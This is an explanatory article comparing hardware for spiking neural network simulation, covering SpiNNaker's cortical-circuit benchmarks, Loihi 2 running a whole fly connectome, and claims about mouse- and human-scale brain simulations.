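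Knight and Furber tested the idea on a network of 80,000 neurons with 8,000 inputs each, simulated in 1 ms steps. The new arrangement fitted an average of 170 neurons per core, counting both kinds of core, compared with an estimated 60 under the old one. But the rate of deliveries levelled off at around 100 million per second once a chip had more than nine synapse cores, because the shared memory could not supply rows any faster.

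Rhodes and colleagues adapted the method to the cortical circuit. The circuit produces about 25 spikes per step on average, but at busy moments it can produce 55 excitatory and 38 inhibitory spikes. Almost every group of neurons has to receive them all, and one core could process only about 26 per step. They therefore gave each group of 64 neurons one core to update the neurons, two to process excitatory spikes and one to process inhibitory spikes. In the version with random background input, a fifth core generated that input.

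The cores in a group exchanged data through the chip's shared memory, so the background input no longer travelled as packets. In the earlier version, some cores had received more than 300 of these packets per step. Moving the neurons to other cores also left room on the synapse cores for buffers of 255 steps, so long delays no longer required extra cores.

The circuit ran in real time, with each 0.1 ms step of simulated time taking 0.1 ms to compute. Rhodes and colleagues reported this as the first real-time simulation of the model on any machine. The simulation used 318 chips with constant background input and 404 with random input, an average of 13 to 16 neurons per core. At that density, the million-core machine would hold roughly 13 to 17 million cortical neurons, compared with a billion at 1,000 per core.

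The statistics again matched NEST's, despite some lost spikes. SpiNNaker made 0.8% fewer deliveries than NEST with random input and 3% fewer with constant input. These figures only approximate the loss, because the number of deliveries also varies with the random wiring of each run. In addition, Rhodes and colleagues compared both SpiNNaker versions with a NEST run that had random input.

Energy per delivery fell to about 0.6 µJ, a tenth of the earlier figure, because the running time was shorter. The machine drew more power, about 590 watts compared with 277 in 2018, but finished in a twentieth of the time. The boards would have used about 70% of the energy even if they had been switched on but idle.

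The team also ran the circuit several times for 12 hours at a stretch. This required synchronizing the boards, since each has its own clock crystal and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. One core sent a time signal every two seconds, and the others adjusted their timers, which stayed within 5 microseconds of one another. A cluster running at a third of real-time speed would have needed a day and a half for the same simulation.

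### What overtook it

SpiNNaker held the speed record for about two years. The table gives the main results on the full circuit, most of which Senk and colleagues collected. A real-time factor below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 5.9 µJ |
| 2018 | CPU cluster, 12 nodes | 2.5 | 9.9 µJ |
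| 2018 | CPU cluster, 3 nodes | 4.6 | 5.8 µJ |
| 2018 | One GPU (Tesla V100) | 1.8 | 0.47 µJ (estimate) |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60–0.63 µJ |
| 2021 | One GPU (RTX 2080 Ti) | 1.06 | 0.25 µJ |
| 2021 | One GPU (Titan RTX) | 0.7 | No figure |
| 2022 | One server node, 128 CPU cores | 0.67 | 0.33 µJ |
| 2022 | Two server nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 µJ |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes (IBM INC-3000) | 0.25 | 0.28 µJ |
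| 2023 | One GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 µJ |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 0.048 µJ |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 0.044 | 0.013 µJ (processors only) |

SpiNNaker was never clearly the most energy-efficient option. In 2018 the Jetson TX2, a small GPU for embedded devices, needed 0.3 µJ per delivery, though it ran 25 times slower than real time. The server results come from *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), which used NEST on a conventional machine. Within a few years, a general-purpose simulator on one server could beat a purpose-built machine, which is probably the most awkward result for neuromorphic hardware.

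The two FPGA machines reached their speeds by different methods. The IBM system regenerated its synapses from random seeds, the memory-saving method described earlier, which cannot reproduce a measured connectome. The neuroAIx cluster stores its synapses, so its result is better evidence of what a machine could do with real wiring. It fetches the synapses in advance so that its circuits seldom wait for memory, and it has direct links between distant boards to reduce the number of hops a spike makes.

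The last two rows differ by less than they appear to, because Schöfmann and colleagues measured only the power of the four Graphcore processors, while the neuroAIx figure includes external memory and the rest of the boards. Schöfmann and colleagues also cite an estimate by Lindqvist and Podobas of 0.009 µJ for an FPGA, which covers only the chip's programmable logic. These figures are not enough to determine which design uses the least energy at the wall socket.

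The speeds also exclude preparation. Schöfmann and colleagues needed 130 seconds to build the table that routes spikes, more than three times as long as the chips then took to simulate 15 minutes of activity. A researcher can save and reuse the table, but would have to build a new one after changing the wiring.

BrainScaleS, an analogue machine from Heidelberg University, is far faster than anything in the table. It gives each neuron its own electronic circuit on a silicon wafer and runs 10,000 times faster than real time, using at most 0.012 µJ per delivery. But a wafer has only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of the number in the cortical circuit. The BrainScaleS team had to shrink the model and change its synapse equations, so Senk and colleagues left the result out of their comparison.

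All these machines use far more energy per delivery than the brain. Van Albada and colleagues estimate that a delivery in human cortex uses 19 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a billionth of a µJ) if neurons fire four times per second on average, and 760 femtojoules if they fire once every ten seconds. Even the Graphcore figure is about 17,000 to 700,000 times higher.

### SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker2, which Manchester developed with the Technical University of Dresden, keeps the basic design of many small ARM cores and a packet network. The biggest change is the manufacturing process, which went from 130 nm, already old when the cortical benchmark began, to 22 nm. Senk and colleagues expect about ten times the capacity per unit area and ten times the energy efficiency.

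A chip now has 152 cores instead of 18. Each core has 128 kilobytes of local memory, up from 96 for program and data combined. The shared memory has grown from 128 megabytes to 2 gigabytes, or from about 7 to 13 megabytes per core. Most synapses are still stored in shared memory, so the cores still have to fetch rows from it.

The arithmetic has changed more. The new cores handle floating-point numbers directly, which removes the rounding of weights that van Albada and colleagues had to manage. Special circuits compute the exponentials that neuron models use for decay. They also generate random numbers, a task that took up a fifth of the working cores in the 2019 simulation with random input. Each core also has a block of multipliers for conventional neural networks, but these multipliers are of little use for delivering spikes.

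The comparison by Senk and colleagues does not include measurements of SpiNNaker2 on the cortical circuit, so the tenfold improvement is still an expectation. If energy use did fall tenfold, SpiNNaker2 would use about 0.06 µJ per delivery, close to what the RTX 4090 achieved in 2023.

SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells the hardware, has placed large systems with research centres. In November 2025 it announced one for the University of Texas at San Antonio (SpiNNcloud, 2025), as part of THOR, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation to give researchers shared access to neuromorphic computers. The company advertises "over 393 million neurons". This figure is best read as a capacity, since the company names no model of that size and doesn't say how many connections each neuron has. If the connections were as dense as in cortex, the capacity would be much lower, as it was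 on the first SpiNNaker.

In October 2026 the company changed its name to Sparxity and announced a rack called JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Sparxity (2026) lists sparse machine learning and large scientific simulations as the rack's uses, with a design target of 18 times lower energy use for some machine-learning work. A neuroscience group at Jülich is involved, but the company says its next generation of hardware will be entirely for running AI models. Brain simulation shaped SpiNNaker's design but no longer seems to be the main market.

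### Special or general hardware

Senk and colleagues reasonably propose that special hardware should beat mass-produced CPUs and GPUs running the best available software on at least one measure. SpiNNaker met this standard for speed in 2019, and the neuroAIx cluster met it in 2023, but SpiNNaker no longer does. For a circuit of this size with fixed weights, a single good graphics card is now a better choice. It is nearly four times faster than the 2019 SpiNNaker run and uses about an eighth of the energy.

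The age of SpiNNaker's chips accounts for some of this. Halving the size of a chip's features fits four times as many transistors in the same area, and a program that can use them all should run four times faster. Senk and colleagues found that CPUs and GPUs roughly followed this rule on the cortical circuit, while SpiNNaker and the FPGA machines did much better than the rule predicts for chips of their generation. They infer that specialized chips made with modern manufacturing processes could run 100 times faster than real time, while conventional ones would have difficulty reaching ten times.

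That inference is weaker than the comparison behind it. Going from 130 to 22 nm should multiply the number of transistors by 35, yet SpiNNaker2 is expected to bring about a tenfold gain. Power consumption also stopped falling in step with transistor size at around 65 nm, as Senk and colleagues acknowledge, so a modern chip can't run all its extra transistors at full speed.

Their argument about delays is more convincing. At 100 times real time, a 0.1 ms step must finish in one microsecond, but a message between two servers takes 0.5 to 5 microseconds. GPUs have a similar problem, since starting a task on one takes at least 2.5 microseconds and a widely used GPU simulator starts four per step. That alone limits the simulator to about ten times real time. Graphcore's machine-learning chips have since run faster than that, so the limit doesn't apply to all commercial hardware.

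SpiNNaker's largest gain came from software. Between 2018 and 2019 it became 20 times faster on the same model of chip, although the second run also used more chips. The team could reorganize the work because the cores are programmable. On a machine with fixed neuron and synapse circuits, a neuron with too many inputs has to borrow synapses from neighbouring neurons, which then can't be used. But *Building on models* notes that SpiNNaker lacks the mature, well-understood layers of software that CPUs and GPUs have, so improving its performance can mean reworking everything from the description of the model to the way it uses the chips.

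Programmable cores may be more valuable for models that learn, which the cortical benchmark leaves out. Knight and Furber measured up to 13 million deliveries per second on a synapse core with fixed weights, but only 1.4 million with STDP, the spike-timing rule. Even so, their synapse-centred method ran a learning network of 20,000 neurons in real time, twice as fast as the older software. It could also train two kinds of synapse at once, with a separate learning rule for each. Senk and colleagues want the next benchmarks to include learning and larger areas of cortex, and machines could rank quite differently on those.

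## Fitting a whole fly brain onto small cores

In the cortical circuit, all the neurons in a population get their connections from the same rule, so any 64 of them need about as much memory as any other 64. Neurons in a real brain are far less alike. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico ran the Berkeley fly model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic research chips.

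The team could use 120 cores on each Loihi 2 chip, and each core has 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. Unlike SpiNNaker, Loihi 2 has no larger memory shared by the cores on a chip, so all the connections into a neuron had to fit on the core that simulated it. The same 128 kilobytes also had to hold a buffer for incoming spikes and the routing lists that direct outgoing ones.

### A few neurons cause most of the trouble

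The average neuron in the model receives about 108 connections. At four bytes each, these take about 430 bytes, so one core could hold the connections of 300 average neurons, and four chips could hold the whole brain.

The neuron with the largest fan-in receives 10,356 connections. Even with a core to itself, it would have less than 13 bytes of memory per connection, and that memory would also have to hold the spike buffer and routing lists. Wang and colleagues found that some neurons with very large fan-in would not fit on any core in the usual format. Neurons with a large fan-out cause a separate problem, because the sending core must store a list of destinations for each of its neurons, and one neuron has 9,783 targets.

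When every core gets the same number of neurons, the outliers greatly increase the number of chips needed. Suppose a core could hold 12,000 incoming connections. The core with the largest outlier would have room for only 15 average neurons beside it, so the limit for every core would be 16. A typical core would be 14% full, and the brain would need 73 chips. If the modeller could fill every core, 11 chips would be enough.

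### Two ways to share memory

A spike message on Loihi 2 specifies a chip, a core and a numbered entry in that core's memory. The receiving core looks up the entry and adds the weights listed there. Unlike a SpiNNaker message, it doesn't identify the sender, so the modeller can decide what each entry stands for. Wang and colleagues tried two arrangements.

Take three made-up neurons, P, Q and R, that connect to neurons T and U on another core. The weights are in synaptic contacts.

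| Sender | Weight onto T | Weight onto U |
|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | +1 |
| Q | +1 | +2 |
| R | +3 | +1 |

In the first arrangement, each sender has one entry that lists all its targets on the core. P's entry contains "T +1, U +1". The core stores three entries with six weights in total. Each spike requires one message, so if all three senders spike, they send three messages.

In the second arrangement, each entry holds one target and one weight, and senders with the same effect on a target share an entry. P and Q share "T +1", P and R share "U +1", only R uses "T +3", and only Q uses "U +2". The core now stores four weights instead of six. But each neuron has to send two messages when it spikes, one for each target, so the three send six messages if each spikes once. If P and Q spike in the same step, the core receives two messages for "T +1" and correctly adds the weight twice.

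The saving is much larger in the fly because many of its connections have the same weight. A large share of them consist of a single contact, and Wang and colleagues stored each weight in nine bits, which allows only 512 values, from −256 to 255. Since all the delays are equal, no neuron could need more than 512 entries, however many inputs it had. The most any neuron needed was 165.

| | One entry per sender | One entry per target and weight |
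|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20 | 12 |
| Cores | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| Most inputs stored for one neuron | 4,096, after trimming | 165 shared entries |
| Messages per spike | One per receiving core | One per connection |
| Average share of core memory used | 80% | 56% |

For the first arrangement, the team had to trim the neurons with the most inputs to 4,096 connections each, keeping a sample of the connections and rescaling their weights. The second arrangement, which used 12 chips, kept every connection, so Wang and colleagues describe it as the full, unmodified connectome. The wiring is unmodified, but 1,091 of the 15 million weights were outside the nine-bit range, and the team had to set them to the nearest limit. This reduced the strongest inhibitory connection from 2,405 contacts to 256.

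The second arrangement also produces far more messages, because the neuron with 9,783 targets must send a separate message to each every time it spikes. It still ran faster than the 20-chip version in the team's preliminary tests. But Loihi 2 is built to send small messages efficiently, and the same approach would probably be slow on an ordinary cluster.

A bigger drawback is that shared weights can't change independently. If learning strengthened the connection from P to T, it would also strengthen the one from Q to T. The method also depends on the fly model's single delay. In the cortical circuit, where delays vary, two senders could share an entry only if both their weights and their delays matched.

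Programmable chips can instead divide one neuron's inputs among several cores. The 2019 SpiNNaker simulation did this with its separate synapse cores. Schöfmann and colleagues do it for every neuron on their Graphcore chips. They divide the sending neurons into 16 groups, each core stores the connections from one group, and the cores then add up their results. A fly neuron with 10,356 inputs would have about 650 per core if they were spread evenly, and every connection would keep its own weight. However, their program has run the cortical circuit, and the fly's uneven wiring would be harder to balance across cores.

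### Filling the cores

Wang and colleagues assigned neurons to cores with a greedy procedure, meaning one that makes the best immediate choice and never goes back to revise it. They set three limits for each core, on its neurons, its incoming connections and its outgoing connections. The program then worked as follows:

1. Take the next neuron in the model's numbering.
2. Put it on the first open core that has room for it under all three limits.
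3. If that core has almost reached any limit, close it.
4. Repeat until every neuron has a place.

Suppose each core can hold at most three neurons and 300 incoming connections, and the first four neurons have 100, 250, 120 and 60 connections. The first neuron goes on core 1. The second would bring core 1 to 350 connections, so it goes on core 2. The third and fourth go on core 1, which then has 280 connections and is full because it holds three neurons. A neuron with unusually many connections uses up most of a core, and small neurons fill the remaining space.

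The incoming limit counts connections after compression. With shared weights, each neuron's share of that limit depends only on its inputs, so the modeller can calculate it in advance. With one entry per sender, the number of outgoing messages depends on which targets are on the same core, so the estimate changes when neurons are assigned to different cores.

The team adjusted the limits until the result filled whole chips. On 12 chips, a core held an average of about 96 neurons, but some held far fewer. The routing lists reached their maximum size first, so the cores used only 56% of their memory. A better procedure could probably save more. This one isn't designed to put neurons that often signal to each other on the same core or on neighbouring chips, and Wang and colleagues suggest accounting for the distances and bandwidth between cores.

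### Checking the chips against the software

The original fly model runs in Brian 2, a simulator popular with neuroscientists. To move it to Loihi 2, the team first rebuilt it in STACS, a parallel simulator that already divides a network into parts. This let them test each change the chips required before making it on the hardware.

The team used the Berkeley group's sugar experiment, in which about 20 sugar-sensing neurons receive random input at 150 Hz. Because the input is random, no two runs produce the same spikes, so they ran ten trials on each system and compared each neuron's average firing rate on Loihi 2 with its average rate in Brian 2. Most of the rates agreed, but a cluster of the most active neurons fired too slowly on the chips, and some other neurons fired slightly too fast.

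Wang and colleagues traced both differences to changes they had made. In Brian 2, each random input forces a sugar neuron to spike at once. On Loihi 2, the input goes through the neuron's slower input variable, so the spike comes later, and two inputs close together may produce only one spike. When the team made this change in STACS, the most active neurons fired more slowly. When they capped the large weights, the other group fired faster. With both changes, STACS matched the chips.

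This is good evidence that the chips compute the modified model correctly, at least for sugar. Only about 0.3% of the neurons were active in the test, so most of the wiring never carried a spike. Many of the capped weights could matter in other behaviors without affecting this one. The team also judged the agreement from plots of the firing rates, so it is hard to say how large an error they could have missed.

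Recording the spikes was difficult because each chip has only 992 spike counters for about 11,500 neurons. All the neurons on a core shared a single counter, which kept the identity of the last neuron to spike. If two spiked in the same step, the counter recorded only one of them. This lost less than 0.1% of the spikes in the sugar test, but it would lose many more in a brain with higher activity.

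### Speed depends on how much of the brain is active

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a paper on running worm models on the same chip, calls the Sandia result "strong evidence" that neuromorphic hardware can handle real connectomes. That is a fair judgement of capacity, but the results for speed are more mixed.

Besides the sugar test, Wang and colleagues made every neuron spike at random at a chosen average rate. They scaled down the connection strengths so that arriving spikes had almost no effect, which prevented runaway activity without changing the number of messages the chips had to deliver. The table gives the seconds needed to compute one second of model time.

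| System | Sugar test | 0.5 Hz | 5 Hz | 10 Hz | 40 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 | 4.42 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| STACS, 8 processes | 2.66 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | 0.054 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| Loihi 2, 1 ms steps | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1.41 | 4.8 |

Loihi 2 falls behind real time between 5 and 10 Hz. If its run time rises linearly between those rates, it falls behind at about 5.3 Hz with 0.1 ms steps and about 6.9 Hz with 1 ms steps. Brian 2's run time changes much less because Brian 2 spends most of it updating neurons, whether or not they spike.

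In the sugar test, the active neurons fired at about 30 Hz, but the average across the whole brain was only 0.1 Hz. The chips therefore did little except move from one step to the next, and using a tenth as many steps made them more than four times faster. At 40 Hz, both versions have to deliver about 600 million spikes, and the longer steps save only 17%.

That comes to roughly 100 million deliveries per second across the 12 chips. A single SpiNNaker chip reached about the same rate in Knight and Furber's tests. Their network was much denser, so one message could start many deliveries, whereas on Loihi 2 each delivery needed its own message. The sharing scheme that made the brain fit is probably a large part of why the simulation slows down when the brain is more active.

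The speedup depends on the network's activity and the time step. James Aimone, one of the Sandia team, claims in slides that small connectomes run "100x faster" on neuromorphic hardware. With both systems using 0.1 ms steps, Loihi 2 was 82 times faster than Brian 2 in the sugar test, 54 times faster at 0.5 Hz and 2.4 times faster at 40 Hz. It was more than 100 times faster only with 1 ms steps. These longer steps also round the model's delay from 1.8 to 2 ms and its recovery time from 2.2 to 2 ms, although the firing rates in the sugar test stayed close.

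The sugar test also favors the chips because the model has no background activity. Adding some would probably make the model more accurate, but it would also remove much of Loihi 2's advantage. At a background rate of 4 Hz, the average in rodent cortex, the chips would take about 0.8 seconds per simulated second. That is still more than ten times faster than Brian 2, but much slower than in the sugar test.

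The team switched off the spike counters for the timed runs because recording slows the chips considerably, so a researcher who needs the spikes will get less speed. Brian 2's run time varies a great deal between setups. Shiu and colleagues reported five minutes per simulated second, nearly 70 times longer than Brian 2 took in the Sandia test. Loihi 2's speedup in the sugar test would be more than 5,000 if it were calculated from their figure.

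### One FPGA, a laptop and the missing GPU

The Sandia comparison covers two CPU simulators and no GPU. Other developers have since run fly connectomes on different hardware, though with different inputs and sometimes with a different fly's connectome.

*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) reports the best documented result, running the male fly's brain and nerve cord on a single inexpensive FPGA. This network has about 70% more connections than the Sandia model and uses the same neuron time constants and threshold. With 0.1 ms steps, the chip took an average of 87 ms to compute 100 ms of activity, and never more than 93 ms in 2,000 tests.

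Ye's design keeps the neurons' states in fast memory on the chip and the connections in ordinary memory outside it. The processor needs every neuron's state at every step. Storing the states outside the chip would require 17 gigabytes of traffic per second, more than six times what the board's memory can supply. The connections can be stored there because the processor needs a neuron's connections only when that neuron spikes.

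The states were still slightly too large for the chip, at 41 bits per neuron. Ye reduced them to 24 bits, partly by using spare codes to record how long a neuron must wait before it can spike again. This changed the exact timing of most spikes, but average firing rates differed from those of the uncompressed version by less than a quarter of a spike per second.

Spikes waiting for their delay to pass also took too much space. Ye queues one record per spike, rather than one per target, because a neuron in this network can have 11,200 targets. The simulator looks up the targets when the spike is due. Because every delay is 1.8 ms and a neuron can't spike again for 2.2 ms, each neuron has at most one record waiting. This reduces the largest possible queue from 195 megabytes to 1.3 megabytes.

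FPGAFly shows that a fly connectome doesn't need a dozen chips, and it keeps a separate weight for every connection. But its speed is hard to compare with Loihi 2's. Ye showed the network images of handwritten digits and gave part of the visual system a constant input, so the network's activity doesn't correspond to any column in the Sandia table. Five of 28 more demanding inputs made it run slower than real time. In a detailed simulation of the chip, nearly 8% of steps took too long even with an ordinary image, which could be a problem for a robot that needs each step on time.

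There is less evidence on GPUs. Günaydın's *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install* offers a game in which the player steers a simulated fly by stimulating its neurons. On an Apple M2 Pro laptop, his GPU program needed about 4 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. On the same machine, NEST, which runs on the CPU, needed about 1.5 seconds, and a separate multicore CPU program needed 2.2. These are an independent developer's own figures, and his program updates the neurons only once per ms, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they make it harder to accept the claim by Sandia National Laboratories that such wiring is "poorly suited for traditional computing methods", at least for a brain as small as a fly's.

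A laptop GPU running inside a browser is a poor guide to what a powerful one could do, but the cortical circuit allows a rough estimate. An RTX 4090 graphics card makes that circuit's roughly 960 million deliveries per simulated second in 0.27 seconds. The fly at 40 Hz needs only 600 million, though it has 1.8 times as many neurons. Even if running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the card would need about half a second, less than a tenth of Loihi 2's time. In the sugar test, Loihi 2 would probably be faster, because the overhead of starting tasks on a GPU, described earlier, is about 0.1 seconds per simulated second, twice Loihi 2's total time.

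The fly's short, uneven lists of connections could make the card slower than this estimate, and so could the software. *Spark* (2026), a paper on a new simulator, reports that the GPU version of Brian 2 ran slower than every CPU version on a network with pools of about 10,000 neurons. The network may have been too small to use the GPU fully, and it produced many spikes, which that software handles poorly.

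GPUs also make it easier to study learning. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, moved the Berkeley model to a GPU and allowed 18,674 connections to change. These run from the cells that represent odours to the output neurons that make the fly approach or avoid an odour. After 30 pairings of an odour with artificial punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their responses to other odours changed little. On Loihi 2, each of these connections would need its own entry. They are only about 0.1% of the total, so the rest might be able to share entries, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

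Asis also applied the common filter that drops connections of fewer than five contacts. The filter makes a brain easier to fit onto small cores, but it changes the results. The trimmed model, which also had some altered transmitter signs, fully reproduced only 8 of 13 results from the Berkeley group. When Asis restored the weak connections, learning changed the difference in firing rate between the avoidance and approach neurons by 29 spikes per second, up from 11. The avoidance neurons, whose activity had barely changed in the trimmed model, also became more active.

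## Scaling to mammalian brains: what "brain-scale" machines and simulations contain

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Several groups nevertheless describe their systems as mouse-scale, monkey-scale or human-scale. The label can mean that a machine has room for that many neurons or that someone has run a network of that size. In both cases the wiring is invented or estimated, because nobody has a connectome for any mammal.

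### Machines with room for a billion neurons

The first table lists the builders' stated capacities for four neuromorphic machines. These are hardware limits, and no one has run a brain model that reaches them.

| Machine | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip (IBM) | 2014 | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | About 0.07 watts |
| DeepSouth (Western Sydney University) | Announced 2023 | — | 228 trillion synaptic operations per second | — | — |
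| Hala Point (Intel) | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | Up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University) | 2025 | 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 50 | About 2,000 watts |

Hala Point has 111 synapses per neuron, which is close to the roughly 108 connections each fly neuron receives but far below the thousands a neuron in mammalian cortex receives. The low figures result from how designers divide up memory. If synapses take up nearly all of it, a machine with M bytes can hold about M ÷ (k × b) neurons, where k is the number of synapses per neuron and b is the number of bytes per synapse. Cutting k from 10,000 to 100 therefore allows 100 times as many neurons with the same memory. According to Wang and colleagues, IBM fitted a million neurons onto each TrueNorth chip by reducing the number of synapses per neuron.

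Ranking machines by neuron count can be misleading because it ignores the number of synapses. Darwin Monkey can hold slightly more neurons than the 1.86 billion the K computer simulated in 2014, but the K computer's network had about 110 times as many synapses. In 2012 IBM reported a software simulation of TrueNorth cores with 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses, or about 256 per neuron.

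Even the synapse capacities are hard to reach with real wiring. Hala Point contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and the Sandia team needed 12 for one fly brain. At that density, Hala Point would hold 96 fly brains, with about 13 million neurons and 1.4 billion connections in total, each around 1% of the stated capacity. If the cores that the Sandia team could use had to hold 128 billion synapses, each synapse would get about one bit of synapse memory, so Intel's figure probably assumes one-bit weights or weights that many synapses share.

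Western Sydney University rates DeepSouth by its speed, 228 trillion operations per second, which it compares to the human brain's. That speed would allow an average firing rate of 2.3 Hz if the brain has 100 trillion synapses, but if it has 1,000 trillion, the average would be only 0.23 Hz, which is below the usual range in human recordings. The speed also doesn't measure how many different synapses the machine can store.

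### What happens when neurons have too few inputs

A modeller can try to make up for missing synapses by strengthening the rest, but this changes how the network behaves. Suppose a neuron has k inputs of weight w, each firing independently at an average rate f. Its average input per second is k × f × w, with a standard deviation of w × √(k × f). To keep the average the same with fewer inputs, the modeller has to raise w in proportion to 1/k, so the standard deviation grows as 1/√k.

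Cutting a neuron's inputs from 10,000 to 111 makes each one 90 times stronger and the random variation about 9.5 times larger. A neuron that needed many nearly simultaneous spikes to fire might now fire after one or two. A network of such neurons has as many cells as a brain region, but they respond to different patterns of input than the region's own cells do.

A whole-brain average can also make an accurate model look too sparsely connected. Most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with about four main inputs each. A model could therefore have a low average and still be accurate, provided that its cortical neurons had thousands of synapses and its granule cells had few. The number of synapses per neuron in each region is more informative than the whole-brain average.

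### Networks that people have run

The second table covers simulations that took place.

| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Source of the wiring | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IBM "cat-scale" cortex | 1.6 billion | About 8.9 trillion | About 5,500 | Modular plan | 643 for each Hz of average firing rate |
| 2014 | K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 6,000 | Random | 2,482 |
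| 2024 | Fudan human-scale model | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | MRI scan | — |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | About 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Rules based on mouse databases | 32 |
| 2025 | Macaque visual cortex on 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 5,900 | Tracing experiments and rules | 15 |
| 2025 | Test network on Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | Random | — |
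| 2026 | CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | MRI scan | — |

The speeds of the IBM and K computer runs come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an early paper on the Fudan model. It gives the IBM network 0.887 trillion synapses. This is probably a misprint for 8.87 trillion, because other accounts of the same run give several thousand synapses per neuron.

The table omits power because few of these groups report it. Fugaku as a whole draws about 30 megawatts on a standard benchmark. At that rate, simulating one second of activity in the mouse cortex model would take roughly 270 kilowatt-hours.

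### Eighty-six billion neurons from a brain scan

Two groups in China have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University did so in 2024 with 14,012 GPUs. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated roughly twice as many synapses using 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built from ARM processors. Each node is a separate computer with 608 cores.

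The wiring in CerebroSim starts with MRI, which divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 voxels for the cortex and 1,536 for everything else. They divided 16 billion neurons among the cortical voxels and 70 billion among the others, in proportion to the volume of grey matter in each. Diffusion scans, which track water moving along nerve fibres, gave a rough strength for the link between any two voxels. The team converted these strengths into probabilities, and a computer drew individual connections at random from them.

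The scan has about 20,000 voxels, so it supplies at most 400 million of these strengths. The model has 100 trillion synapses, or 250,000 for each measured strength. An average cortical voxel contains about 870,000 neurons, and which of them connect to each other is entirely random.

Every voxel holds a small circuit of LIF neurons with random background input. Feng and colleagues describe no separate circuit for the cerebellum, although it is wired very differently from cortex. Weights and delays are drawn from bell-shaped distributions and never change. They left out plasticity because, they write, biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

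Random, fixed wiring also makes the model easier to store. CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a seed whenever the neuron spikes, as the IBM FPGA machine did. In a test on 144 nodes, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 22%. The saving from regeneration would disappear with a measured connectome.

Communication was harder because a typical spike message in the whole-brain run contained 357 bytes, but the network links reach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore send messages through relay nodes, which bundle those going the same way. They also use the brain's delays. A spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the machine can usually send it early, while the processors are busy with something else. Compared with standard communication routines,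 this improved the whole program's performance by 59 to 262%.

CerebroSim scales well. In weak-scaling tests, which enlarge the machine and the problem together, it kept 91% of its efficiency as both grew 128-fold. In strong-scaling tests, which give a fixed problem more hardware, four times as many nodes ran the whole-brain model about 3.8 times faster, or 94% of the ideal. But the program performed only 24 quadrillion floating-point operations per second, about 1% of those nodes' peak, which is typical of a program that spends most of its time moving data.

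The main phase took about 49 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't say how long a period of brain activity that covered, so readers can't calculate how far the simulation was from real time. The activity they show comes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

CerebroSim has almost 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex model that the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese groups presented in November 2025. Each needed most of a leading supercomputer. The models differ so much in size mainly because the mouse model requires more calculation per cell.

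Like the Blue Brain Project's model, the mouse model uses multi-compartment neurons, but it has about 300 times as many. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the title of the paper cited in the University of Electro-Communications' announcement (2025). Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, rounds the number of neurons up to almost 10 million and says they cover 86 regions. The model includes only the cortex, and about seven-eighths of a mouse's neurons are outside it.

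According to *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation*, the simulation's data came from two public collections, the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The database holds the shapes of individual neurons and recordings of how they respond to injected current. To build the atlas, researchers labelled the neurons in one small area of a mouse's brain, traced where their axons went, and repeated this in many mice. The atlas shows how strongly one region projects to another, but not which cells connect. The modellers had to fill in those connections by rule, and the resulting model is a composite of many mice.

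The Fugaku model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, which is closer to reality than the human-scale models but probably still too low. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that anatomists have imaged has 523 million synaptic contacts and roughly 75,000 neurons, or about 7,000 contacts per neuron. If each synapse in the model stands for one contact, the model has about 40% of the real number.

The team used the Allen Institute's Brain Modeling ToolKit to turn the data into a network and ran it on a new simulator called Neulite, as GEN's *Brain simulation* describes. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, with an average of 62 neurons per node. Each node has 48 cores, so each core handled little more than one neuron on average. Even so, one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

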